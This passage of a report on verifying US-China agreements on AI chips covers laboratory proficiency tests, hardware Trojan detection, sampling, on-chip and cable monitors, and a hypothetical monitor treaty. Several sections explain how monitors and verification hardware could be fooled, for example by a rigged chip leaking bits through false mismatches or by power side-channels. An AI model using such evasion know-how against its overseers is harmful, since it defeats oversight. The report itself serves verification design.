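| India | Defence Research and Development Establishment | A, A, A |
| India | Indian Institute of Chemical Technology | C, C, B |
| Iran | Defense Chemical Research Laboratory | A, A, A |
| Pakistan | Defense Science and Technology Organization | A, A, A |
| Russia | Military Research Centre | A, A, A |
| Russia | State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology | A, A, A |
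| United Kingdom | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Porton Down | B, A, A |
| United States | Army Chemical Biological Center | A, A, A |
| United States | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | B, A, A |

These grades do not look politically biased. Russia, China and Iran have perfect recent records, while three of the four laboratories apparently under suspension are in countries allied with the United States.

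### What a proficiency test involves

In the 58th test, whose results the OPCW (2026) published in March, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers. The organisers had added seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas and is also left when the gas breaks down. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 identified all seven with sufficient evidence and received an A. Eight received a B, three a C and two a D.

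Laboratories are graded on their evidence as well as their answers. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because its data did not adequately support any of the identifications. Participants discussed the preliminary results with OPCW staff and then had two weeks to comment. A laboratory that has made a mistake must explain the cause and its corrective action in writing before it may take the next test.

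Rivals also help run the tests. For a 2026 test on biomedical samples, the OPCW (2025) chose Britain's laboratory at Porton Down to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results. Either laboratory could misuse its role, but neither controls the whole test.

### From a sample to a finding

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The inspected state may keep a portion, so its own experts can check the result. The OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands splits the rest and sends each chosen laboratory a share, along with blanks and controls.

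A blank is the same kind of material as the sample, such as soil, without the chemical in question. A laboratory that finds nerve agent in a blank has probably contaminated it. A control contains a chemical that the OPCW has added, so a laboratory that misses it has made a mistake. Proficiency tests also use blanks and controls. In a presentation on these tests, Atas lists two samples for each participant, each with its own pair.

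Using several laboratories makes it hard for one state to determine the result. If the OPCW picked two at random from the 25 laboratories not under suspension, a state that ran two of them would have a 1 in 300 chance of supplying both. A group of friendly states that ran five would have a 3.3% chance of supplying both, but only about a 0.04% chance of supplying all the laboratories if the OPCW picked four. In practice the OPCW chooses deliberately and can leave out states with an obvious interest, though it then has to persuade everyone that its choice was fair.

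### The dispute over Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter. British scientists identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group. Soviet chemists had developed these agents at the Moscow institute that now runs one of Russia's designated laboratories. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected its own samples, and four designated laboratories analysed them. On 12 April the OPCW reported that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent.

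Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential information from the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he claimed that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and its precursor. He added that NATO countries had stocked BZ and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. Lavrov acknowledged that Spiez had also found a Novichok agent, but said its concentration was suspiciously high.

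The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered on 18 April, explaining in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the precursor, known as 3Q, came from a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two laboratories had correctly reported the precursor, which had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. In those samples, the laboratories had identified no chemical besides the nerve agent.

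Lavrov therefore seems to have based his claim about the precursor on a real laboratory result that he presented out of context. He cited one of the laboratories against the organisation that had summarised its work, rather than dismissing the laboratories as incompetent. That argument is easy to make when outsiders cannot read the laboratory's report.

Secrecy made the claim harder to refute. The OPCW had refused a Russian request to name the laboratories, and it does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratory wrote them. A Spiez spokesman, quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018), said his laboratory's contract prevented it from confirming or denying anything. Other governments had to rely on the OPCW's own account of what was in the control sample.

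The OPCW could reduce this problem without naming any laboratory. Before sending the samples, it could write down what each control contains, add a long random number and publish a digest of the text. If a dispute arose, it could release the text, and anyone could check that it matched the digest. A match would show that the OPCW had not invented the control afterwards, but not that the container held what the text described.

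There are good reasons to keep the laboratories' names secret. On 13 April, the day before Lavrov spoke, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch government later said the officers had planned to travel on to Spiez.

The analysis was also limited to identifying the chemical and could not show who had used it. A laboratory that found a hidden circuit in a chip would face much the same limit, since the vendor, the factory or an intelligence agency might have put it there.

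### The IAEA and the use of international staff

The International Atomic Energy Agency relies more on its own employees. Its inspectors take samples at nuclear plants, and its laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyse many of them. It also has a Network of Analytical Laboratories with members in the United States, Russia and other countries. Their work includes checking for tiny particles of enriched uranium in dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces. The agency replaces each plant's name with a code, so a laboratory should not know whose sample it has.

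The agency can therefore compare a national laboratory's result with its own, and a state that distrusts foreign laboratories can rely on an international one. But international staff still come from particular countries. In the 1990s the United Nations commission that searched for banned weapons in Iraq borrowed many of its experts from governments. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military, without the commission's knowledge. The commission's successor employed its inspectors directly.

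If a body that examined AI chips employed its examiners directly, this would reduce conflicts of interest but not remove them. Most people who can find a hidden circuit learned how at chip companies or in government laboratories, and many would expect to return there. States would probably want a right to reject individual examiners, as they have with IAEA inspectors, but that right can also weaken inspections. In 2023, Iran used it to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors of its enrichment plants.

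### What would transfer to chips

A proficiency test for chip laboratories is feasible in principle, and researchers have already run experiments on detecting altered chips. An organiser could mix altered chips with sound ones and ask each laboratory to identify the altered chips, describe the changes and explain how it found them. A laboratory that reported a sound chip as altered would lose marks, which would discourage careless accusations.

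Test chips would cost far more to make than soil samples with an added chemical. An organiser can change firmware cheaply, but altering the circuits of an advanced chip before manufacture means paying a factory for new masks, the patterns used to print the circuits. The tests would therefore probably use older and smaller chips, so a laboratory might have an excellent record on simple circuits and still be unable to examine an H200 properly.

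Planted alterations could also test a laboratory's honesty, but only up to a point. Suppose there are five alterations, four planted by the organiser and one real. A laboratory that could not tell them apart and concealed one at random would have an 80% chance of concealing a planted one and exposing itself. But if the laboratory's own government had inserted the real one as a backdoor, the laboratory might recognise it and report only the other four. Only a laboratory outside that government's control could then expose the backdoor.

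Several laboratories can each examine an identical copy of the same firmware. Taking a chip apart destroys it, however, so they would have to examine different chips from the same batch. If only one laboratory found a hidden circuit, it might have been more skilful than the others, or its chip might have been the only altered one. That laboratory would have to keep the chip's remains and detailed images so that others could check its finding.

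Chips are also hard to make anonymous. The OPCW and the IAEA can hide where a sample came from, but anyone who opens an Nvidia chip will soon recognise it. A laboratory would therefore always know which government stood to gain if the chip passed.

Chip laboratories differ most from chemical laboratories in their need for design secrets. A chemical laboratory can identify a nerve agent from its physical properties, without the recipe or any help from the maker, and it knows roughly what kinds of chemical to look for. A chip laboratory has to find an unwanted function that may look like billions of legitimate transistors, and it can do this far better with the design files.

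Each laboratory that receives those files is another possible leak. Suppose that each had a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. With two laboratories, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4%. With 25, it would be

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. A large network therefore makes it harder for one government to control the findings but easier for somebody to steal the design. A chip vendor would probably accept two or three laboratories at most.

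A broad network of laboratories could use common tests to measure a chip's speed or record what it transmits, because this work requires few design secrets. Comparing the circuits with the design files would have to remain with a small group, even though this is the work on which the host has most reason to want many independent opinions.

### A shared data centre in a neutral country

A neutral country could host computers instead of examiners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a mutually trusted data centre, similar to the shared one Harack and colleagues propose. A verifying state could use it to repeat part of the inspected state's declared work without that state having to hand over its AI model.

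The host would save its model at intervals during training, and the verifying state would pick some of the intervals at random. For each one, the shared data centre would start from the saved model, repeat the declared calculations and compare the result with the next saved model. If the host had lied about 1% of the intervals, checking 300 would expose at least one lie about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). In a training run of 100,000 intervals, that would mean repeating 0.3% of the work, so the shared data centre could be small. These checks would not detect training on chips that the host had never declared.

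A site in a neutral country would be out of reach of either rival's police, and both sides could guard it. But it would hold extremely valuable secrets, which the neutral government might want for itself. A treaty should bar the host country's intelligence service from the site, given Switzerland's own use of Crypto AG.

The centre would still need foreign chips, since no neutral country designs and manufactures advanced AI chips on its own. If it used Nvidia's, China would worry that the chips might leak Chinese models or falsely report a match when the centre checked an American training run.

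Repeating each interval on both American and Chinese chips would make a match much harder to fake, since a cheat would have to control both. The results would rarely be identical, because different chips round numbers differently and add them in a different order. The parties would have to agree on how large a difference to accept, and a cheat might hide a small change within it. Using both kinds of chip would also increase the risk of leaks, because either kind might contain a hidden transmitter.

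The defence against leaks would resemble the information barrier for warheads. The parties could shield the room, keep it off outside networks, destroy the chips after use and let out only a yes or no for each interval. A rigged chip that controlled 300 answers could still send out 300 bits, more than enough for a typical 256-bit encryption key. But it would have to report false mismatches, which would quickly attract attention.

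*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such infrastructure "a tall order" and recommends starting on it early. The task is somewhat more manageable because the amount of work is small. The parties could use older, simpler chips, accept slower checks, and buy many more chips than they needed so that each side could take some apart. They would still have to establish that the chips matched their design, but only for a few thousand in one building instead of millions around the world.

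## Technical checks that reduce reliance on the evaluator

Each state would depend much less on a laboratory's honesty if it could check the chips itself or use them safely unchecked. Checking an advanced AI chip is largely infeasible, so most technical proposals try to shift trust to something simpler, such as a small chip from an older factory or a piece of glass fibre.

### Why a finished chip is hard to check

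An H200's 80 billion transistors lie beneath a stack of wiring layers and are far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. An electron microscope can show them, but only at the surface. A laboratory therefore photographs one layer, removes it and photographs the next, which maps the chip but destroys it. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image an advanced chip without destroying it, and they are unsure whether even the destructive method would work on a complete one. X-rays may eventually help. In 2024 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used them to image part of a modern processor at a resolution of 4 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but first had to cut out a tiny sliver.

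An evaluator who destroys one chip to examine it also learns little about the next, because nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical. Running the same tests on both can miss a hardware Trojan, which can lie dormant until it receives a particular input. If the trigger is a 128-bit number, a laboratory that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

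A perfect map of a chip is useful only if inspectors have something to compare it with. In their appendix on securing the whole stack, from software down to circuits, Baker and colleagues separate three questions: whether the chip matches the layout in the vendor's files, whether that layout matches the circuit the vendor claims to have designed, and whether that circuit is free of backdoors. Researchers who study hardware Trojans often trust the designer and suspect only the factory, but a state that buys its rival's chips has to suspect both. Inspectors could try to regenerate the layout from the circuit, much as British inspectors tried to rebuild Huawei's software. But chip design programs may produce a different layout each time, and the computation for a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

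Some malicious changes to a chip barely show up in a photograph. In 2013 researchers described a Trojan that altered only the dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties, and left the shape and wiring of the transistors unchanged. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calls such Trojans nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. That is a little too pessimistic, because another team revealed changes of this kind in 2014 with a special imaging technique, but the technique adds time to an examination that is already slow.

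### Comparing real chips with their design files

The best public evidence on how well imaging works comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study from Bochum, Germany. Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined chips from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). A smaller number means a newer process with finer features.

The researchers had the chips and the design files because Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so he altered the files instead. As the red team, he made ten changes per chip at random positions, each involving a standard cell, a ready-made block of transistors that performs one logical operation. Some changes made it look as if the factory had added a cell, and others as if it had replaced one cell with another.

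The blue team had to find the differences without knowing where they were. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the layer of cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design file.

| Generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
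| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The three changes it missed were replaced cells on the newest chip. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row. Ruhr University Bochum quotes Puschner as cautiously optimistic. The researchers expect better results from a clean room, microscopes built for imaging chips, and machine learning.

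A blue team that misses three changes in ten could still detect many Trojans, because many would need several changed cells. If the team had a 70% chance of noticing each change independently, it would notice at least one of three about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). However, a real attacker would choose the least conspicuous changes rather than random ones.

The bigger problem is scale. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre, while an H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres. At the same rates per square millimetre, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the processor, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The H200 also has much finer features, which need sharper images that take longer to capture. The blue team photographed only the layer of cells, so it would probably have missed a change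 confined to the wiring above. It also assumed that the design files were trustworthy, which an American or Chinese inspector could do only for chips designed in their own country.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to speed up the work. A laboratory could take one copy of the chip for each layer, strip every copy to a different depth and photograph all the layers at once. It could also process several samples together, or use many electron beams in parallel. Machines with 260,000 beams already exist, but they draw patterns for chip factories rather than photograph them. All these methods need more equipment, and some destroy more chips.

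Scanning only the most sensitive parts, such as the hardware root of trust and the memory that holds the first start-up code, would be faster. If these occupied one square millimetre, a microscope as fast as the one in Bochum could photograph their cells in about 37 hours. But a genuine root of trust could be a decoy that the rest of the chip ignores, so the laboratory would still have to trace how it connects to everything else.

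### How many chips to take apart

Since imaging destroys a chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose that a share p of the chips carries an alteration and that the inspectors always recognise it. The chance of finding at least one altered chip among n chosen at random is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors need to sample 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. That number hardly depends on the size of the shipment. At roughly $30,000 per H200, destroying 299 chips would cost about $9 million, which is 3% of the value of a 10,000-chip shipment and 0.05% of the value of a 600,000-chip one. If the inspectors recognised an altered chip only 70% of the time, they would need 427 samples.

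If only one of 10,000 chips is altered, the same sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. Inspectors would have to destroy 9,500 chips to raise that chance to 95%.

| Threat | Altered chips among 10,000 | Chance that 299 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitors that hide part of a large training run | 100 | 95% |
| A small group of chips that can disrupt a shared network | 10 | 26% |
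| One chip that leaks data from its neighbours | 1 | 3% |
| A backdoor in the common design | 10,000 | 100%, but every sample matches the design files |

Sampling works well against cheating that needs many chips. A state trying to hide a large training run would gain little from a handful of false monitors, so the verifying state can accept the small chance of missing them. Sampling similarly protects the host against a shutdown function that must be in a large share of the chips to work.

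A single altered chip may be enough for espionage. Harack and colleagues give the example of a compromised device in a group of AI chips that exchange unencrypted data, which could give an outsider access to a large amount of secret material. They consider it infeasible to guard against this by inspecting finished chips. Laboratories can reduce the risk by letting the host pick its chips at random, since the vendor then can't direct an altered chip to a particular data centre. But a vendor that altered one chip in a thousand would still get some altered chips into a large data centre.

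### Simple chips from older factories

Chips with few transistors and large features are much easier to check. Harack and colleagues say laboratories can reliably image old single-layer chips, and the blue team in Bochum found every change on the three older generations.

In 2019, physicists at Princeton described a prototype information barrier for warhead inspections built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see with an optical microscope. If the chips come from old stock, anyone who planted a backdoor in them would have had to anticipate the inspection decades earlier. The inspectors still have to trust the detector and the software, and make sure nobody swaps the chip for a modern imitation.

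Older chips are much slower. A 6502 of that era performs less than a million instructions a second, whereas an H200 performs about 990 trillion operations. Harack and colleagues expect the loss of speed to be greatest in AI chips and the equipment that connects them, because these have gained most from newer factories. A simple chip could not train a model, but it could compare two results or control whether a message leaves a room. A 90-nanometre chip could do much more, such as sign the replies for a location check.

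The signature would then prove only where the simple chip was, so something would have to hold the two chips together, such as a tamper-resistant enclosure that the verifying state trusted.

### Open designs

Publishing a design lets both sides, and everyone else, look for backdoors in it. OpenTitan, a project Google started with several partners, has done this for a hardware root of trust. Anyone can read and simulate most of the design, and in 2025 the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began manufacturing chips based on it. OpenTitan is therefore much closer to practical use than most proposals for AI treaties.

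An open design does not show that a particular chip follows it. The factory's basic building blocks and some analogue circuits remain proprietary, and the factory could add something that is not in the design. If Nvidia built OpenTitan into an AI chip, a rival would also have to establish that the chip depended on it. Inspectors could apply the Bochum method to the small area containing OpenTitan, photographing it and using the public files as the reference design.

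Nvidia would have to change its hardware and perhaps publish the designs of the parts that connect to the root of trust. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips has reportedly already been stolen, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems. A vendor is unlikely to find this very persuasive, because its newer designs would still be worth protecting.

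Openness also helps attackers, especially if there is little time to fix the flaws reviewers find. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some parts of a verification system and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat could not prepare for every check. This would suit the sensors that a verifying state installs, but would work much less well for a chip in the host's data centre, because the host would treat any confidential part as a possible backdoor.

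### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, performs checks on a separate secure processor, placed beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor monitors the data going in and out. Its rules are in software, so the parties can change them without replacing the hardware. For example, the processor might record that a calculation took place, or encrypt a trained model before it leaves the enclosure.

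This would allow states to verify compliance with rules on AI chips even if neither side could inspect the chips. They would have to trust the secure processor, its key and software, and the enclosure, and be confident that all the AI chip's communication passes through the processor. States could much more realistically examine a small processor with an open design together than an H200, but no enclosure is certain to withstand tampering by a state that has years to practise on copies.

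Placing the processor close to the AI chip lets it monitor more data but is harder to engineer. Data moves between AI chips and their memory at terabytes per second, through parts that sit in the same package. Nvidia also owns the technology that connects its chips to one another. Baker and colleagues conclude that intercepting data at this level would require replacing or modifying some of the most advanced components in the system. In 2025 they listed developing suitable interception devices and tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved research problems. They counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, far less than the cost of developing a commercial AI chip.

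A flexHEG that can block forbidden calculations can also stop permitted ones, so the host would care a great deal about who may change the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the host were one of them, it could prevent a hostile shutdown but also block enforcement against itself. A flexHEG that only records what happens would avoid the dispute over who controls enforcement.

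### Monitors outside the AI chip

States could also attach monitors to each server's cables and power supply without changing the AI hardware. Network taps, which copy the data on a cable, are commercial products that stock exchanges already use. A tap on a server's connection has to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, a tenth or less of the data flow at the chip. Recording everything would still fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so the tap would have to sample or summarise the data.

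A power meter provides a cruder check. If a data centre declares a small amount of work but uses as much electricity as it would at full capacity, inspectors know something is missing from the declaration. But very frequent readings can harm the host. Harack and colleagues cite work in which an observer who measured a chip's power 1,000 times a second could extract data from the AI model it was running. They think averages over longer periods would be safe, although the verifying state would learn less from them.

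Monitors can be retrofitted, and their makers can keep them much simpler than an AI chip. The verifying state still has to trust that no data bypasses them through a small radio transmitter, an undeclared cable or a signal sent over the power line. Inspectors would have to examine the room and guard it afterwards. Miniaturisation makes transmitters easier to hide, just as it makes chips hard to inspect.

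### Devices from both sides on the same cable

As with a warhead detector, each side will distrust a tap that the other supplies. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of using one tap from each side. Both taps would calculate a digest of the same data, but only the host's would keep the data.

If the digests match, the verifying state knows that the host has recorded the same data that its own device received. If the host can also see everything the foreign device sends, it knows that the device has reported the correct digest and nothing else. Missile inspectors could compare readings in the same way when each side hung its own scale from one chain. If the two devices disagreed, a third from another country would help to show which was wrong.

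Each side must still trust its own chip, but the two sides no longer have to trust a common one. The devices also have to be different enough not to share a flaw, even though buying identical parts would save money. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of being able to corrupt each device. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance of corrupting both is 1%, but if both devices use the same vulnerable component, it stays at 10%.

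Aircraft and railways use redundant computers that compare results, mainly to guard against accidental faults. Using them against sabotage by a state is newer and less tested. Two or three sets of monitors also cost more than one, and every disagreement needs an investigation.

### A system that needs no mutually trusted chip

The most developed version of this approach comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rivals can both trust. In his design, each side relies on its own processors, and both jointly inspect only simple analogue parts that control where data can go.

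The most important of these parts is a fibre splitter, which sends the light from one cable into two. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together, so inspectors can examine the joint under a microscope and confirm that it contains no logic that could hide a backdoor. Another part is a data diode, which lets signals travel only one way.

The system first records what the AI servers do. Splitters copy the traffic between the servers and the outside world to taps, which calculate digests. The host keeps the original data and calculates the same digests, so it would notice if a tap sent anything else. The digests then pass through the host's relay, which turns the light into electrical signals and back into light, and sends the digests in batches. This removes information that a hostile tap might have hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter returns a copy of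 the relay's output to the tap, so the verifying state can check that the host has not altered the digests.

Later, the verifying state picks some digests at random. The host must produce the matching data inside a sealed auditing room in its own data centre. At least three small computer clusters work there, one trusted by the host, one by the verifying state and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the digests, repeats the declared calculation and tests whether the calculation complied with the rules. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and both sides see it.

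Repeating an AI calculation takes a powerful processor, which may be impossible to check. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a powerful processor and a small, trusted device. The device gives the processor the inputs but withholds the answer that the host has claimed, so a corrupted processor would lack the information it needs to match a false claim. The device then compares the processor's answer with the host's.

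The method needs results that match exactly, but different chips usually round numbers differently. Cankaya argues that an auditor can reproduce the results bit for bit if the host records a few details, especially how many requests the chip handled together. He has demonstrated this with a small language model, but an efficient version for much larger models still needs engineering work. If that work succeeds, a cheat could no longer hide small changes within an agreed margin of error.

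Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing room. They let the host prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data it used, so no foreign computer would have to see that data. But producing the proofs is slow. One published system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifying state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules.

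The two sides would still have to trust the inspectors and guards, the analogue parts and the completeness of the taps. The auditing room is particularly sensitive because the verifying state's computers would handle the host's models and customer data there. A hostile cluster could leak one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing with the others. Cankaya proposes a limit on the number of such mismatches, beyond which an investigation would begin. Some mismatches would be real hardware errors, so the parties would need a way to tell these from attempts to cheat before a mismatch became a diplomatic crisis.

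He wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, since nobody has built the system. Many of the components are on sale, and researchers have built a programmable network switch that removes hidden signals from traffic. A version with fixed circuits, which would be harder to tamper with, does not yet exist. No one has shown that the combined parts can withstand a determined attack.

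The design would suit a reciprocal treaty much better than an export control, because the host has to admit inspectors, store records and answer challenges. It could also reassure China about hidden transmitters in Nvidia's chips, which would have trouble getting data out of a guarded and monitored room. But it would not reveal a chip that was set to stop working on a certain date.

### Could a rival plant a flaw in a joint design?

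Under several of these proposals, engineers from rival states would design devices together. Harack and colleagues consider joint or open development necessary for parts of a verification system, and note that American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification. But a hostile engineer could suggest a component, constant or protocol step with a weakness known only to their government, and if someone found the weakness later, it would probably look like an honest mistake.

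The NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG shows that this danger is real. It also weakens the argument that a state would not plant a flaw in equipment it has to use itself, because the NSA could expect to be the only one able to exploit the backdoor. The Juniper intrusion later showed that others could too.

The parties can take some simple precautions, such as refusing any component whose purpose they do not understand and generating every constant by a public method that leaves no room for choice. They can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. This works best for small designs, and it cannot reveal a flaw in the specification.

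Publishing the design would bring in reviewers who work for neither government. Harack and colleagues suggest paying large rewards for newly discovered flaws and raising them as the design matures. They argue that open review might find problems that both the United States and China would miss. A foreign intelligence service could offer more than the official reward, but it would have to find and buy off everyone who discovered the flaw. EUCLEAK persisted for a long time in certified chips, which suggests that even many reviewers can miss a flaw if they all look in the same places.

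The strongest protection is to share as little as possible. The two sides could agree on a short written specification, then each build their own device and compare the outputs. A flaw in one device would not automatically appear in the other, and neither side would have to show the other its circuits. The specification could still contain a deliberate flaw, but a few pages are much easier to examine than a chip.

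Joint supervision of a factory that makes advanced AI chips would offer much less protection against a planted flaw, because there would be far too much to examine. It would also expose the secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nobody has yet developed a way to supervise production without revealing these secrets, but Harack and colleagues note that such a method would allow very efficient verification mechanisms inside the fastest chips.

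## Terms for evaluators in an agreement on AI chips

Even when each side relies on its own processors, both have to accept some parts of the system. An agreement between states would have to specify who examines those parts, how long the examination may take and what happens if the two sides disagree.

### What published proposals say about approval

Two surveys of verification methods assume that both sides will approve the equipment. Baker and colleagues describe "mutually vetted" devices that intercept data between chips, and small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure. They also suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a NIST contest try to break proposed designs. The contest would probably help most with trust, provided Chinese experts could enter it, because the Chinese government would give little weight to an American intelligence agency's verdict.

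*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses similar language. It discusses testing AI models in a trusted execution environment, where only "mutually approved code" could run. This is a protected part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's owner. The two sides would be approving the code but not the processor, which would still come from one side's vendor, and the survey warns that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. As a simpler option, it suggests that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras. The host would want to examine the cameras too, because they would be foreign devices in a sensitive building.

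The word "mutually" implies that each side can refuse, but the parties would still have to decide whether a refusal needs a reason, who keeps the equipment during the examination and whether approval covers the next software version. Arms control negotiators had to settle such details even for simple neutron detectors.

### Where US–China talks stand

The American and Chinese governments are at a much earlier stage. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met at a summit in Washington the same month and agreed on another round in November and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

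The channel would depend on each state reporting its own incidents, so neither would have to let in the other's equipment. Even this requires institutions that the two countries partly lack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects the work to need dedicated technical staff.

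*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three likely topics for the November round of US-China AI talks: defining and grading AI risks, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing more countries into the discussion. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, a topic closer to evaluators' work.

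Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's foreign ministry spoke more cautiously of keeping AI under human control and named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

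Neither Xinhua's summary of the September results nor 玉渊谭天's list for November mentions verification equipment. The understandings announced so far contain no limit on AI computing for such equipment to verify. The governments scheduled their next dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site udn.

Experts expect little more for now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Shenzhen meeting took place amid new American restrictions on AI chips and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese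 spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After that, American officials would probably be even less willing to open Nvidia's designs to Chinese examiners.

### A hypothetical agreement on monitors

The following agreement is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. The United States and China limit the size of AI training runs, and each, as the verifying state, supplies the monitors placed at the other's declared AI data centres. Each monitor is a box on the network cables that calculates digests of the traffic, with a meter for average power use. Examiners may open the boxes but not the AI chips.

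#### Nomination and veto of evaluators

Each side nominates five laboratories and a list of examiners. The other side may strike out up to two laboratories without giving a reason, so at least three remain. It may reject an examiner only on listed grounds, such as an earlier breach of the rules or recent work for a competing vendor.

China could nominate CNITSEC, and the United States could nominate a laboratory with ties to the NSA. Each laboratory would report to its own government, so neither government would have to believe that the other's laboratory was neutral.

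Finding capable laboratories may be harder than agreeing on them. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of the main American federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no equivalent central body, and several ministries share supervision of AI. Because these organisations mostly deal with AI models, the American and Chinese governments would probably look to weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies for people who can take a monitor apart.

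#### Shared requirements

Both sides test the monitor against one written list of requirements. The list states what the monitor measures, every message it may send, and the attacks it must withstand, including those by a host with months of physical access. A side that rejects a monitor must name the requirement that the monitor fails. A monitor also fails if it has any function that is not on the list, so a supplier cannot defend a hidden function by saying that nobody banned it.

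#### Access to designs

The supplier hands over the monitor's circuit files, source code and build tools, and the other side has 90 days to study a new model. For AI chips and servers, examiners see only the documents that describe the port the monitor connects to.

The key a monitor uses to sign its reports must stay secret from both sides. If the supplier loaded the key at the factory, it could keep a copy and forge evidence of a violation. The monitor therefore generates its key after installation, while both sides watch, and outputs only the public key, which others need to check its signatures. The host's examiners should look closely at the random number generator, because a backdoor like the one suspected in Dual_EC_DRBG could let the supplier predict the signing key.

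#### Choice of samples

The host randomly chooses which of the delivered monitors to install and which to take apart. The two sides keep several more as reference copies for later disputes, locked in a store that opens only with keys from both.

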